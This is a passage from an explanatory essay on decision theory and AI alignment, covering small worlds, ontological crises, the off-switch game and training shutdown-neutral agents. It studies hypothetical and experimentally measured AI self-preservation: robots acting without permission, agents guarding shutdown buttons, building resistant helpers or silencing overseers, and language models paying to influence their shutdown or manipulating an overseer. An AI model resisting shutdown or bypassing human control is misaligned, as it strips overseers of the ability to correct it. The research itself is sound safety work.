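An outcome in Savage's theory has to include everything the chooser cares about, and Savage knew that nobody could fully meet this requirement. He contrasted two proverbs, "look before you leap" and "you can cross that bridge when you come to it". Anyone who took the first to its extreme would have to choose a single policy for the rest of their life, covering every possible state of the world in minute detail. Savage called this "utterly ridiculous" and added that people cannot even plan a picnic or play chess that way. They apply the theory to a "small world", a model with few enough states and outcomes to think through.

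A more detailed model can reverse a choice. When half the eggs were rotten, the cook did best to break the sixth egg into a saucer. That calculation assumed that a rotten egg always ruins the omelet. Suppose the cook thinks there is an 80% chance that one rotten egg among six would go unnoticed, and that the omelet would then be as good as any other. Breaking the egg into the bowl is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.9, so the cook should skip the saucer. The cook then remembers that an unnoticed rotten egg makes somebody ill one time in ten, an outcome worth −3. An omelet with an unnoticed rotten egg is now worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 on average, and the saucer is best again.

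| What the model includes | Bowl | Saucer | Throw away |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rotten egg always ruins the omelet | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| A rotten egg may go unnoticed | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| An unnoticed rotten egg may make somebody ill | 0.74 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

The cook's tastes are the same in all three rows. Each outcome in a simple model is a gamble in a more detailed one. If the cook had valued "rotten egg in the bowl" at its correct average from the start, all three models would have given the same result, but working out that average requires the detailed model.

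Savage found another fault that remains even when the averages are right. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 50% chance of rain, and we offer her bets with an umbrella as the prize. An umbrella is worth 3 to her if it rains and 1 if it doesn't. A bet on rain is therefore worth 1.5 to her and a bet on dry weather 0.5. She will choose between such bets exactly like someone who values umbrellas equally in all weather and thinks rain 75% likely. In general, if P(B) is her real probability for an event B, the probability that fits her bets is

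Q(B) = P(B) × (average value of the prize if B happens) / (average value of the prize overall).

Her choices can satisfy all of Savage's conditions within this small world, so the mistake would not show up as an inconsistency. But an AI system that relied on the 75% figure would advise her to pay £6 for a ticket that pays £10 if it rains, although she thinks the ticket is worth only £5. Savage thought people were unlikely to be misled in this way, but he could find no practical test for the fault and called that "ground for caution".

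Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, reads Savage as restricting his theory to small worlds. Savage's own wording is milder, since he still thought "look before you leap" was the right principle to study. Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, stresses that people construct their small worlds. He sees an expected-utility calculation as an argument by analogy, good or bad, that compares a real decision to a gambler's decision in a game of chance.

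The analogy is fairly good for routine work such as deciding on refunds. Benavoli and colleagues assume that the lists of states and outcomes in their refund example are exhaustive. If a customer returns a heater because it caught fire, a system that considers only money and the returns policy has no reason to warn other buyers. *Rationality, decisions and large worlds* calls this kind of gap "state space uncertainty", which arises when the chooser's list of states leaves out something that can happen.

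### When two outcomes count as the same

Even someone who foresees everything has to decide which differences between outcomes matter. The economist Amartya Sen gave the example of a guest who wants as large a slice of cake as possible but thinks it rude to take the largest. The guest takes the small slice when the host offers a small and a medium one, but takes the medium slice when the host also offers a large one. No utility function over slices fits both choices, because the first requires the small slice to have higher utility than the medium one and the second requires the opposite.

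The conflict disappears if we count "taking the largest" as part of the outcome. We can give a utility of 0 to taking the largest slice, 1 to a small slice when there is a larger one, and 2 to a medium slice when there is a larger one. The guest then maximises utility both times. Sen concluded that we cannot tell whether choices are consistent without knowing what the chooser is trying to do.

If we may add any detail we like, though, even a guest who picks slices at random will fit some utility function, just as the twitching robot did. To limit this, John Broome argued in his 1991 book *Weighing Goods* that we should count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. One of his examples is Maurice, who would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him, and would rather stay at home than visit Rome,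 because sightseeing bores him. But if the choice is between home and the mountains, he goes mountaineering, because staying at home would be cowardly. His preferences seem to form a cycle, but they don't if we count staying at home after turning down the mountains as a different outcome from staying at home after turning down Rome. Broome's rule allows this distinction only if avoiding cowardice is a good reason to prefer one to the other.

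Broome's rule restores some content to the consistency conditions, but somebody has to judge which preferences are rational, and the formal theory doesn't help with that. A philosopher who thinks that reason places no limits on what people may prefer can't use the rule. For AI designers, choosing the list of outcomes is therefore an ethical decision. If they leave out "taking the largest", a system that learns from the guest's choices will have to treat the guest's polite choices as random error.

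The finer descriptions also create comparisons that are hard to observe. The guest can never choose, at a single table, between taking a medium slice when it is the largest and taking it when a larger one is available, but completeness still requires a preference between the two.

### When a machine's model of the world changes

People's lists of outcomes change as they learn, and so would a machine's. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (Peter de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent whose utility function applies to the states in its model of the world, called its ontology. Suppose programmers teach an agent classical physics and tell it to keep a room at a certain temperature, which they define by the movement of atoms. If the agent then switches to quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as clearly defined objects, in which case it can no longer calculate how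 good a state is.

Programmers could avoid this problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensor readings, which keep the same meaning whatever the agent believes. De Blanc rejects this because people who build a machine usually want it to change the world, and sensor readings are only a proxy for those changes. An agent with that goal might also tamper with its sensors.

He instead proposes translating the new model into the old one. For each state s in the new model, the agent works out the probability φ(t | s) that s corresponds to the old state t. It then values s at the average of the old utilities:

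U_new(s) = the sum, over all old states t, of φ(t | s) × U_old(t).

To find φ, de Blanc also uses a translation in the opposite direction and adjusts the two until each model simulates the other as well as possible. For example, if the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts there what an action would do, and translates the result back, the answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The two models should also predict similar sensor readings. De Blanc measures the differences with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and looks for the translations that minimize the total.

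De Blanc tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc's program started from random translations and improved them step by step. It sometimes got stuck on inferior answers, so he ran it ten times and kept the best result, which is shown in the table below. The last column applies the same translation to a different goal, standing on the third square of the old corridor.

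| New square | Old square it corresponds to | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was the third square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal chances | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The method gives the sensible answer for de Blanc's goal. With the other goal, the agent goes to the fourth square, which is next to the right end, as the old third square was. That is correct if the programmers wanted it one step from the right end, but wrong if they wanted it two steps from the left end, perhaps because there is a socket there. In a corridor of four squares these were the same place, so the old utility function doesn't record which they meant, and a better search for the translation would not recover that information.

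De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. The method also assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and possible actions.

### Values that refer to a person's own model

An AI system that serves people has to translate their goals into its own model of the world. John Wentworth argues in *The Pointers Problem* that this is the main conceptual obstacle to alignment. People want their friends to be happy, not just to look happy, and they care about strangers they will never meet. They infer how others are doing from what they see and hear, and may never find out whether they were right. So what they value depends on the objects in their models, and some of those objects may not exist.

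Suppose a man wants the ghosts in his house to be happy. If an AI system adopts his model of the world, it will make bad predictions, because there are no ghosts. If it uses a more accurate model, it will find nothing in the house that corresponds to the ghosts.

Wentworth also explains why the system can't just show people pictures of possible worlds and ask which they prefer. People would give a low rank to a world in which the news showed mass graves, but they might not notice a massacre that never reached the news. The system could then learn that they want massacres kept quiet. It could ask them to rank its actions instead, but they would have to predict the results, and they might lack the concepts to understand some actions, just as premodern people lacked the concepts to judge genetic engineering.

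Ghosts are an extreme case, and Wentworth accepts that many human concepts correspond to real patterns. Studying one tree helps predict what others are like, so even an alien learning about the Earth would probably notice that trees are a kind of thing. The difficulty is probably greater for ideas such as dignity, where people disagree about what the pattern is. Wentworth presents the problem as unsolved but does not prove that it has no solution.

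People also reinterpret their values when their beliefs change. The man who stops believing in ghosts may decide that he really cared about respecting the dead, and look after their graves instead. De Blanc suggests studying how people do this, which may help designers build machines that do it in ways people would accept. But two people who lose the same belief may revise their values differently, so the machine would also have to learn whose revision to follow.

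### Learning the utility function instead of writing it

Beren Millidge, in a post he wrote at the AI safety company Conjecture, argues that nobody can hand-write a utility function for a complex real-world goal. His example is the apparently simple goal of making as many paperclips as possible. The designers have to choose the function's input, and he considers two options.

If the utility function takes the agent's current observations as input, the designers need to know what a universe full of paperclips would look like to the agent. The agent would also lose utility whenever it looked away from its paperclips, so it would spend its time looking at them instead of making more. A new camera could make the function useless.

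If the utility function's input is the agent's estimate of the state of the world, paperclips count even when the agent isn't looking at them. But the function then has to fit the agent's internal representations, which change as it learns. To write a function that kept working, the designers would have to understand how a future superintelligence represents the world.

Millidge concludes that advanced agents will learn their utility functions from examples, though he admits he cannot prove that hand-written ones are impossible. Games such as chess are an exception, because the rules fix the possible positions and determine who has won.

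His argument is mostly about how a machine gets its utility function, and a machine that learns its utility function still has one. He sees advantages in learning the function, since people can correct it with new examples and it should work in new situations about as well as the rest of the system, which is learned in a similar way. But a planner that searches for the highest score will tend to find situations in which the learned function is wrong. The function may also drift as the agent has new experiences.

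*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that no single utility function can express human values. According to the paper, evolution gave organisms many mechanisms for telling good from bad, which arose at different times and respond to different aspects of a situation. This is good evidence that people cannot write their values down, because much of what they value is implicit, but weaker evidence that no utility function exists. The cake guest also responds to context, yet a utility function fits his choices once the outcomes include enough of that context. To show that no utility function could fit human values, the paper would need something like the student's choice of career, where the gap remains even when we describe the options in full.

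### Choosing without a list of ultimate outcomes

All these difficulties assume that an agent must start by assigning values to complete outcomes. Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, for which the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved a representation theorem, doesn't require this. In the Jeffrey–Bolker theory, an agent assigns values to propositions such as "the sixth egg goes into the bowl", which can leave almost everything else open. If propositions A and B can't both be true, their values V and probabilities P must satisfy

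V(A or B) = [P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

For example, the cook can value "a rotten egg goes into the bowl" without a full list of what might follow. If the cook later divides this proposition into an 80% chance that nobody notices, worth 0.6, and a 20% chance of a ruined omelet, worth 0, the original proposition must be worth 0.48. The cook can divide the new propositions further. The Jeffrey–Bolker axioms assume that any proposition can be made more specific, so there is no final level of complete outcomes.

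The AI researcher Abram Demski uses this theory in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* to criticise what he calls reductive utility. On that view, a utility function computes a number from a complete physical description of the universe. If the universe consists of quarks and the agent cares about beauty, the function must include a procedure for finding beauty in an arrangement of quarks. Demski instead lets the agent assign values directly to propositions about people, tables or beauty. The agent infers these things from experience, just as it infers quarks.

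He also argues that reductive utility excludes some reasonable preferences. Suppose an agent gets 10 units of utility if it ever presses a button and −10 if it never does. A program for computing the utility of a complete history would search it for a button press. If the agent never pressed the button, the search would never end.

An agent that works with expectations doesn't need to finish the search. Suppose it thinks there is a 50% chance that it will never press the button, a 25% chance that it will press it on the first day, a 12.5% chance for the second day, and so on. Its expected utility is 0. After one day without a press, the chance that it will never press the button rises to two thirds and its expected utility falls to about −3.3, and after two days its expected utility falls to −6. Pressing the button is worth 10 at any time, so the agent presses it immediately.

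This doesn't always work, because if a randomly chosen computer program presses the button when it halts, the chance of a press can be a number that no procedure can compute to any desired accuracy. Demski prefers a version based on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to statements that an agent hasn't had time to prove or disprove. This version lets the agent revise its expectations in any way that doesn't make them too easy to exploit through bets. If there is some benefit in waiting, such an agent may put off pressing the button forever while always expecting to press it later. Demski counts this as an alignment problem because people watching the agent might strongly object.

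The Jeffrey–Bolker theory answers the claim that choice is impossible without a fixed list of ultimate outcomes. It doesn't remove the other impossibility arguments, because it still requires a complete and transitive ranking, though of propositions rather than outcomes. If we describe Eckersley's four populations by four propositions, the conditions on how to rank them conflict as before.

The theory also doesn't tell designers which values to give the propositions, or what the propositions refer to when the agent's model changes. A reviewer of *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* agreed that changing models are a real problem but thought the theory offered only a hint of a solution. A full solution would have to specify the language of the propositions and how the agent revises their values as it learns. The reviewer also mentioned infra-Bayesian physicalism, which is meant to handle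 changing models without giving up utility functions.

The gap matters whenever an agent discovers a distinction that its designers didn't consider. Suppose an assistant values "the user is happy" at 10 and "the user is unhappy" at 0. It then learns that a drug can make people happy, and thinks that 10% of happy users owe their happiness to the drug. If the value of "the user is happy" stays at 10, the formula requires only that

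0.9 × V(happy without the drug) + 0.1 × V(happy because of the drug) = 10.

The pairs 10 and 10, 11 and 1, and 12 and −8 all satisfy this. If the user is unhappy and the drug is the only available remedy, the first two pairs favour giving it and the third favours withholding it. The assistant's old values are consistent with all three pairs, so it needs people to clarify what they meant by "happy".

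## The view that the structure can be loosened

Designers could loosen the structure that the impossibility arguments assume in several ways. They could build an assistant that lets its users decide because it doesn't know what they mean by "happy". They could also leave gaps in a machine's preferences, or give one consideration strict priority over all the others. Each of these designs gives up one condition and has a drawback.

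### Uncertainty about the objective

*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, models a robot whose only goal is to give the person it works for what they want, though it is uncertain exactly what that is. The robot can carry out an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the action is worth 10 to the person with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2, and switching off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. A person who never makes a mistake would allow the action if it was good and stop it if it was bad, so waiting for the person to decide is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The robot therefore does better by letting the person control the off switch.

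The result doesn't depend on these numbers. If u is the action's value to the person, and the person never errs, then waiting for their decision is worth the average of whichever is larger, u or 0. That is at least as high as the average of u, which the robot gets by acting, and at least 0, which it gets by switching itself off.

Real people make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong decision with the same probability e whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth 8(1 − e) − 4e = 8 − 12e. This is more than 4 only if e is below 1/3. If the person errs more often than that, the robot estimates that it would serve them better by acting without permission.

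The threshold also depends on the probability q that the robot assigns to the action being good. If q is at least 2/3, waiting is better only if e is below (2 − 2q)/(2 − q).

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Waiting is better if the person errs less often than |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 33% |
| 0.90 | 7 | 18% |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 2% |

A robot that learns about a person's wishes will usually become more confident, and so less willing to wait, even though its goal is still to serve that person. This is reasonable if its confidence is justified. But a robot that is mistakenly confident will ignore the person in the same way, just when the person most needs the switch.

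Waiting may also lower the payoff, for example by causing a delay. With a person who never errs, and before counting any such loss, waiting is worth 20(1 − q) more than acting. This is only 0.2 when the robot is 99% confident, so a delay that lowers the payoff by more than 0.2 would make the robot act without waiting. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if communication lowers the payoff at all, a robot with no uncertainty will never ask, even when the person is perfectly rational.

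Benavoli and colleagues also add a learning stage to the game. The person first sends the robot a set of choices between options, and the robot uses them to estimate the person's utility function. The choices contain random errors, which are more likely when two options are close in value. They prove that a robot serving a person who makes such errors will defer only if it keeps track of its uncertainty. They ran 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy choices in each. A robot that kept only its single best estimate never deferred. Three approximate methods of tracking uncertainty led to fairly similar decisions, so they recommend even a rough method over none.

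The philosopher Sven Neth gives two reasons for doubt in *Off-switching not guaranteed* (2025). First, a machine may not value learning. Free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that maximises expected utility and updates by Bayes's rule, but other agents may prefer to avoid it. For example, the person in Yudkowsky's version of the Allais problem prefers the gamble before the coin toss, but prefers the certain million after winning the toss. Someone who foresaw this change would pay to lock the switch on the gamble before seeing how the coin landed.

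A very cautious robot might also refuse to wait. Suppose it knows only that the person's error rate is between 0 and 0.5, and it judges each option by the worst case in that range. Waiting is then worth 2 and acting at once is worth 4, so the robot acts. If it had used an average error rate of 0.25, waiting would have been worth 5.

Neth's other reason is that a value-learning robot may not be certain to learn what people actually prefer. The robot sees the person's decision and has to infer the preference behind it. If it has given the person's true utility function a probability of zero, Bayes's rule will never raise that probability, however many decisions the robot sees.

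Benavoli and colleagues reply to several of these criticisms. They model human error from the start, and they argue that a person has no reason to deceive a robot that only wants to serve them, though this may not be true when several people share the robot. They accept that no one has yet solved how a machine should keep updating its beliefs in an open-ended world. They also acknowledge work by Garber and colleagues showing that the guarantee can fail when the robot and the person have different beliefs about the world. For instance, a robot that has detected a gas leak may want to break a window, and a person who can't smell the gas may sensibly switch it off. If the robot expected this, it would have a reason to act without waiting for the person.

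These replies make the model more realistic, but the robot still estimates the person's error rate itself, so in effect it decides when the person is competent to overrule it.

### No preference about how long to run

Thornley suggests training an agent to have no preference between any two histories of different lengths, where a history ends when the agent shuts down. The agent still has preferences between many histories of the same length. This proposal doesn't depend on the agent's opinion of human judgment. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) defines preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers an option if it reliably chooses that option, and has no preference if it chooses at random. When the agent can choose how long to run, it should therefore pick a length at random and then do as well as it can in the time available.

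Outside the laboratory, agents can usually affect only the chances of an early or a late shutdown. Thornley has proved that under some further conditions, an agent of this kind will compare two lotteries X and Y over the same set of lengths as follows. It chooses X if

the sum, over all lengths l, of u(X | l) is greater than the sum of u(Y | l),

where u(X | l) is the expected utility of X if the history has length l. The probabilities of the lengths don't appear in the formula, so the agent gains nothing by changing them. It behaves rather like a person who is sure that nothing they do will affect when they die.

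Suppose the fact-finding agent can leave its shutdown button alone or spend some effort keeping people away from it.

| Action | Facts if history is short | Facts if history is long | Chance of a long history | Expected facts | Sum over the two lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 3 | 8 | 50% | 5.5 | 11 |
| Keep people away | 2 | 7 | 90% | 6.5 | 9 |

An agent that maximises the expected number of facts keeps people away from the button. Thornley's agent leaves the button alone, because it loses one fact by guarding it, whatever the length of the history. If it lost nothing by guarding the button, the two sums would be equal and it might do either. The proposal therefore relies on the agent losing something when it resists shutdown.

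The agent might also create other agents that resist shutdown. In the discussion of *Towards shutdownable agents*, the revised version of the same work, a defender of the proposal admits that neutrality about length does not rule this out. An agent will create helpers if that improves its results at every length. But exact copies of the agent would also be neutral, and making a capable helper that wasn't neutral would probably require a separate training process. The agent also wouldn't give anything up to hide its helpers if the only benefit were avoiding an early shutdown, so people would have a better chance of noticing them.

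### A reward for varying the length

*Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2025) introduced a reward function for training such agents. The agent plays the same small environment many times in a row, but it can't remember earlier rounds or tell which round it is in. In round i, the reward for collecting a coin of value c is

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, a is how many times the agent has already chosen its current length, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the greatest value of coins it could collect in a history of that length. Dividing by m means collecting the maximum in a short history earns as much as collecting the maximum in a long one. The factor in front lowers the reward for a length the agent has chosen more than its share of the time.

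Suppose there are two lengths, λ is 0.9, and the agent has chosen the long history in each of the first two rounds. In the third round, the factor is 0.9 for another long history and 1.11 for a short one. The agent could earn slightly more by alternating than by choosing at random, but it doesn't know what it chose before, so the best it can do is choose at random. Over 32 rounds, an agent that always chooses the long history and collects every coin earns about 15.9. One that chooses each length with equal probability, and also collects everything it can, earns about 32.7.

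In the 2025 experiments, simple agents learned to move around a single gridworld, a small maze of squares. Cullen and colleagues tested whether the training carried over to unseen mazes. They used 976 mazes for training and 200 for testing, each with coins and a button that delayed shutdown. They measured usefulness as the share of the available coins that an agent collects, given the length of run it has chosen. They measured neutrality as the entropy of its choice of length. With two lengths, the entropy runs from 0, when the agent always chooses the same one, to 1, when it chooses each half the time.

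| Training algorithm and reward | Usefulness in new mazes | Neutrality in new mazes |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO, new reward | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C, new reward | 0.742 | 0.769 |

An agent that chose one length about 79% of the time would score a neutrality of 0.75, so these agents still often favoured one length. Cullen and colleagues were surprised that these agents were more useful. Agents trained with the ordinary reward did better in the training mazes but worse in new ones, and Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random discouraged the other agents from memorising particular mazes.

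They also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written descriptions of similar choices. In 1,000 test questions, it chose the best long history 436 times and the best short history 564 times, and never a worse option of either length. With the ordinary reward, it chose the best long history every time. In another test, the model could influence a human overseer in order to run for longer, and it did so in 91% of cases after ordinary training and 47% after the new training. The second figure is hard to interpret, because a model that had merely learned to choose at random between two answers would score about 50%.

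The revised experiments in *Towards shutdownable agents* address this problem. They use two larger but still modest models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and 2,048 training questions about 40 kinds of task. In the main test, the options are lotteries, and a model can raise its chance of running longer by accepting a lower score at every length. This trade always increases the expected score, so an ordinary maximiser would accept it, but a model that satisfied Thornley's condition never would.

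| Model | Average probability of paying to influence shutdown, before and after training | Share of questions on which this was the likeliest answer, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.62 → 0.30 | 59% → 0.6% |
| Llama | 0.42 → 0.23 | 53% → 0% |

Both averages ended well below 0.5, so choosing by coin toss can't explain them. The result is more impressive because the models had seen no lotteries in training. But a probability of 0.30 is still far from zero. If Qwen faced ten such opportunities and sampled its answers with these probabilities, it would give something up to influence its shutdown at least once about 97% of the time. It would almost never do so if it always gave its most likely answer. The model's safety therefore depends partly on how people run it.

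Control questions showed that the models had learned somewhat different things. Qwen still favoured influencing shutdown when this gave a better score at every length, and was nearly indifferent when it didn't lower its score. Llama avoided influencing shutdown even when this would have improved its score at every length. This mistake may be safe, but it departs from neutrality and would make the model less useful.

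Neutrality is meant as a failsafe. If training gives an agent bad goals, the agent should at least not resist shutdown. Thornley expects neutrality to be easier to train than good goals, because it is a simple rule and developers can easily see how long an agent ran. Nobody has yet compared how well neutrality and other safeguards keep working in new situations, though Cullen and colleagues plan to.

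### What neutral agents give up

Thorstad objects that neutrality makes agents much less useful. He compares a neutral agent to somebody who reasons that, whether or not they go to prison for tax evasion, they would rather have kept the money. This person concludes that they shouldn't pay their taxes, overlooking that paying would keep them out of prison. The neutral agent likewise does the best it can for each possible length and ignores its power to change the length.

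Suppose an agent can collect coins worth 2 in a short history, or press a button and collect coins worth 4 in a long one. An ordinary agent presses the button and gets 4. A neutral agent presses it half the time and averages 3. If the long history is worth 1,000 instead, the neutral agent averages 501, and its loss grows without limit as the prize does. The loss is never more than half the prize in this example, but it can be a larger share when there are more lengths. An agent that chooses evenly among ten lengths, only one of which has any coins, loses 90% of the prize.

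Cullen and colleagues recognise that their measure of usefulness leaves this out, because it compares an agent only with others that ran for the same length of time. They haven't yet measured how much their agents achieve overall.

People could avoid much of the loss by deciding how long the agent should run. An owner who wants the 1,000 can press the button. But the owner has to know about the coins, and a neutral agent would not sacrifice anything to tell them if the only benefit was a longer run. Designers would also have to define shutdown carefully. If a flat battery counted as the end of a history, the agent would have no reason to spend time recharging.

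Thorstad accepts that necessary safety can justify some loss of performance, but he doubts that this loss is necessary because he sees only weak evidence that AI systems would resist shutdown in a catastrophe. His objection is most persuasive for agents that must keep themselves running for long periods without supervision. It matters less for an assistant that works on one request at a time, because such an assistant seldom has a good reason to extend its own run.

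### Letting people decline to compare

Gaps in people's preferences can also matter when a machine learns those preferences. Developers who train language models on human feedback usually make annotators pick the better of two answers, even if an annotator can't compare them. Benavoli and colleagues prove that forcing this choice can make a rational person look irrational.

Some proponents of this view assume that a person has two utility functions and, when forced to choose between incomparable options, combines the two functions using a weight that varies from one occasion to the next. Suppose a student has to choose repeatedly between accountancy, which scores 3 for income and 1 for fulfilment, and music, which scores 1 for income and 3 for fulfilment. Her weight on income is normally distributed with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1. She chooses accountancy whenever the weight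 is above 0.5, which is about 84% of the time, and music otherwise. A learner that models her with a single utility function will count her choices of music as mistakes.

However, she never turns down the better-paid accountancy job for the original one, because the better-paid job is better at every weight. A learner that assumes errors depend only on how far apart two options are in value would predict, from her choices between accountancy and music, that she will choose the better-paid job only 60% of the time. The learner can instead recognise a gap from the fact that her choices vary when the options involve a trade-off and are consistent when they don't, even if the second pair is closer in value.

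This matters in the off-switch game because, by the earlier result, a robot that is certain of its estimate will never defer to someone who seems to make mistakes. Even an uncertain robot may stop deferring too soon. The student has made no mistakes, but if the robot took her error rate to be 16% and was 95% confident in its proposal, it would go ahead without asking her, since the limit in the table for that confidence is 9.5%.

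If people are allowed to answer that they can't compare two options, the robot can learn both utility functions. Benavoli and colleagues prove that deferring to a rational person is then never worse than acting or doing nothing. But the robot will often be unable to compare its own options and will have to leave the decision to the person. Benavoli and colleagues also expect the robot to ask more often, because two utility functions are harder to learn than one.

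They conclude that current methods of collecting preferences are "flawed from the start". The proof supports a narrower claim. It depends on people choosing inconsistently when forced to choose, and someone who always used the same weight would appear perfectly rational, so the gap would go undetected. It also concerns a robot playing the off-switch game, so it doesn't show that language models trained on forced choices will avoid human oversight. But collecting "can't compare" answers would take developers little effort and give them information that forced choices don't capture.

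### Strict priority for shutdown

A designer could make obedience to shutdown instructions more important than anything else, rather than rely on the machine's doubts or its indifference. The simplest way is to add a bonus for obeying. If the bonus is 100, the agent will abandon a task worth 80 when told to stop, but it will carry on with a task worth 150.

A larger bonus only postpones the problem. If each task is worth 40, a bonus of 100 outweighs two tasks but not three, so the bonus has to grow with the amount of work the agent might do. An infinite bonus doesn't work either, because an agent that has been obedient so far would value a good day's work at infinity plus 40 and a bad one at infinity plus 10, which are equal.

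Benavoli and colleagues instead give the agent lexicographic preferences, with obedience first and the task second. We can write each option as a pair of numbers. If people tell the agent to stop, stopping scores (1, 0) and carrying on with the task scores (0, 150). The agent compares the first numbers, so it stops, and it would still stop if the task were worth a trillion. If people want it to continue, good work scores (1, 40) and bad work scores (1, 10), so the agent does good work. Benavoli and colleagues prove that such an agent never blocks a shutdown that people want, never causes one they don't want, and ranks tasks the same way whatever the instruction.

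They recommend building in the first number and learning only the second. If the training data didn't record whether people had asked for a shutdown, the agent would learn whichever preference was more common. It would then always want to stop or always want to carry on.

Benavoli and colleagues suggest using the same method to order other requirements, with "comply with shutdown" and "do not kill" at the top, followed by a developer's general instructions and then the user's. They recognise that a robot that put "do not kill" first might refuse to drive at all, just as the delivery robot might never leave its depot.

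They think shutdown is easier to handle because the instruction is clear and people can prepare for the consequences, as when a pilot takes over from an autopilot. This deals with ambiguity, but very small differences in probability remain a problem. Suppose one plan gives a 99.9999% chance that the robot will obey the next shutdown instruction and completes a task worth 1,000. Another gives a 99.99991% chance and achieves nothing. The robot has to choose the second, and it will always test its radio receiver once more instead of doing its job if the test makes obedience even slightly more likely. The proof avoids this problem because its robot chooses whether to obey, and that choice always succeeds.

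Designers could tell the robot to ignore differences smaller than one in a million. But then a long series of changes, each too small to count, could take it from near-certain obedience to frequent disobedience. They could instead treat any chance of obedience of at least 99.99% as good enough. This is probably the most practical solution, but it violates independence. An option with a 99.985% chance would beat one with a 99.98% chance, whatever the tasks were worth. If we mixed each option 50-50 with a third option in which obedience was certain, the chances would rise to 99.9925% and 99.99%. Both would be good enough, so the more valuable task would win, and the ranking could reverse.

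Strict priority also makes the robot obey people when they are wrong. In the first off-switch example, obeying a person who errs half the time is worth 2, and ignoring them is worth 4. Many designers would accept that loss because they trust the person's judgment more than the robot's estimate of it.

### Which results each design escapes

A robot in the off-switch game can leave its off switch alone while still meeting all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. Thornley's first theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that interfering with the button changes only the chance of a press. In the game, interfering also changes the value the robot can expect if nobody presses the button. If a reliable person is free to switch the robot off and doesn't, the action must be good, and its expected value is 10. If the robot has disabled the switch, it learns nothing from not being switched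 off, and the expected value is only 4. As the robot's doubt about the action disappears, the two values converge and the theorem applies again.

Thornley's second and third theorems don't apply to his neutral agents, because those theorems require complete preferences, and his first yields no prediction when running on and shutting down are incomparable. But neutral agents lack preferences only between histories of different lengths. They may still rank histories of the same length on a single scale, and so can misrepresent the student's choice of career. A machine that learns several utility functions from her avoids this. None of these designs avoids Eckersley's conflict between principles about populations, because the contradiction remains even without completeness or continuity, and uncertainty only spreads the violations among the principles.

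Strict priority avoids results that depend on continuity, including the conflict between the delivery robot's three requirements, but Thornley's theorems still apply because they don't assume continuity. An agent that always obeys may still prefer to keep working, and the first theorem then implies that it will try to stop people from giving the instruction. Benavoli and colleagues' model doesn't cover this case, because people have already given their instruction by the time the robot acts.

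The priority on obedience could even give the robot a second motive for silencing people. If its shutdown mechanism has a one-in-a-million chance of jamming, the robot can make disobedience less likely by preventing anyone from telling it to stop. Benavoli and colleagues note that designers can combine strict priorities with incomplete preferences. An agent that was also neutral about length would have no reason to silence people for the sake of its task, but it would still have this second motive unless the designers ranked leaving people free to give the instruction above everything else. The designers would then have to specify every way of interfering with people's decisions, and Thornley doubts that training can do this.

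## Whether trained AI systems have preferences of this kind

Designers need to build in gaps, doubts or strict priorities only if AI systems would otherwise develop complete and consistent rankings. According to the coherence argument, capable systems will develop such rankings because inconsistent systems get less of what they prefer, but Bales doubts that this pressure has much effect. Researchers can test the prediction by giving a language model thousands of choices and checking whether its answers fit a complete and consistent ranking.

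Any behaviour maximises some function of complete histories, so a useful test must fix the list of outcomes in advance. A model with a utility function over that list should give the same answer when a question is reworded or its options are reordered. It should rarely choose in cycles, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, and it should value a gamble at the average utility of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. If the utility function guides what the model does, the model's answers should also predict its actions.

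### The case for emerging utility functions

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which of two outcomes they would prefer, and told them to reply only with "A" or "B". The outcomes came from a set of 500 short descriptions, such as receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, and global poverty falling by 10%. The researchers usually asked each question ten times, and also swapped the order of the options to cancel any bias towards one letter.

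To turn the answers into utilities, they assumed that the utility of each outcome varies from one occasion to the next, following a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

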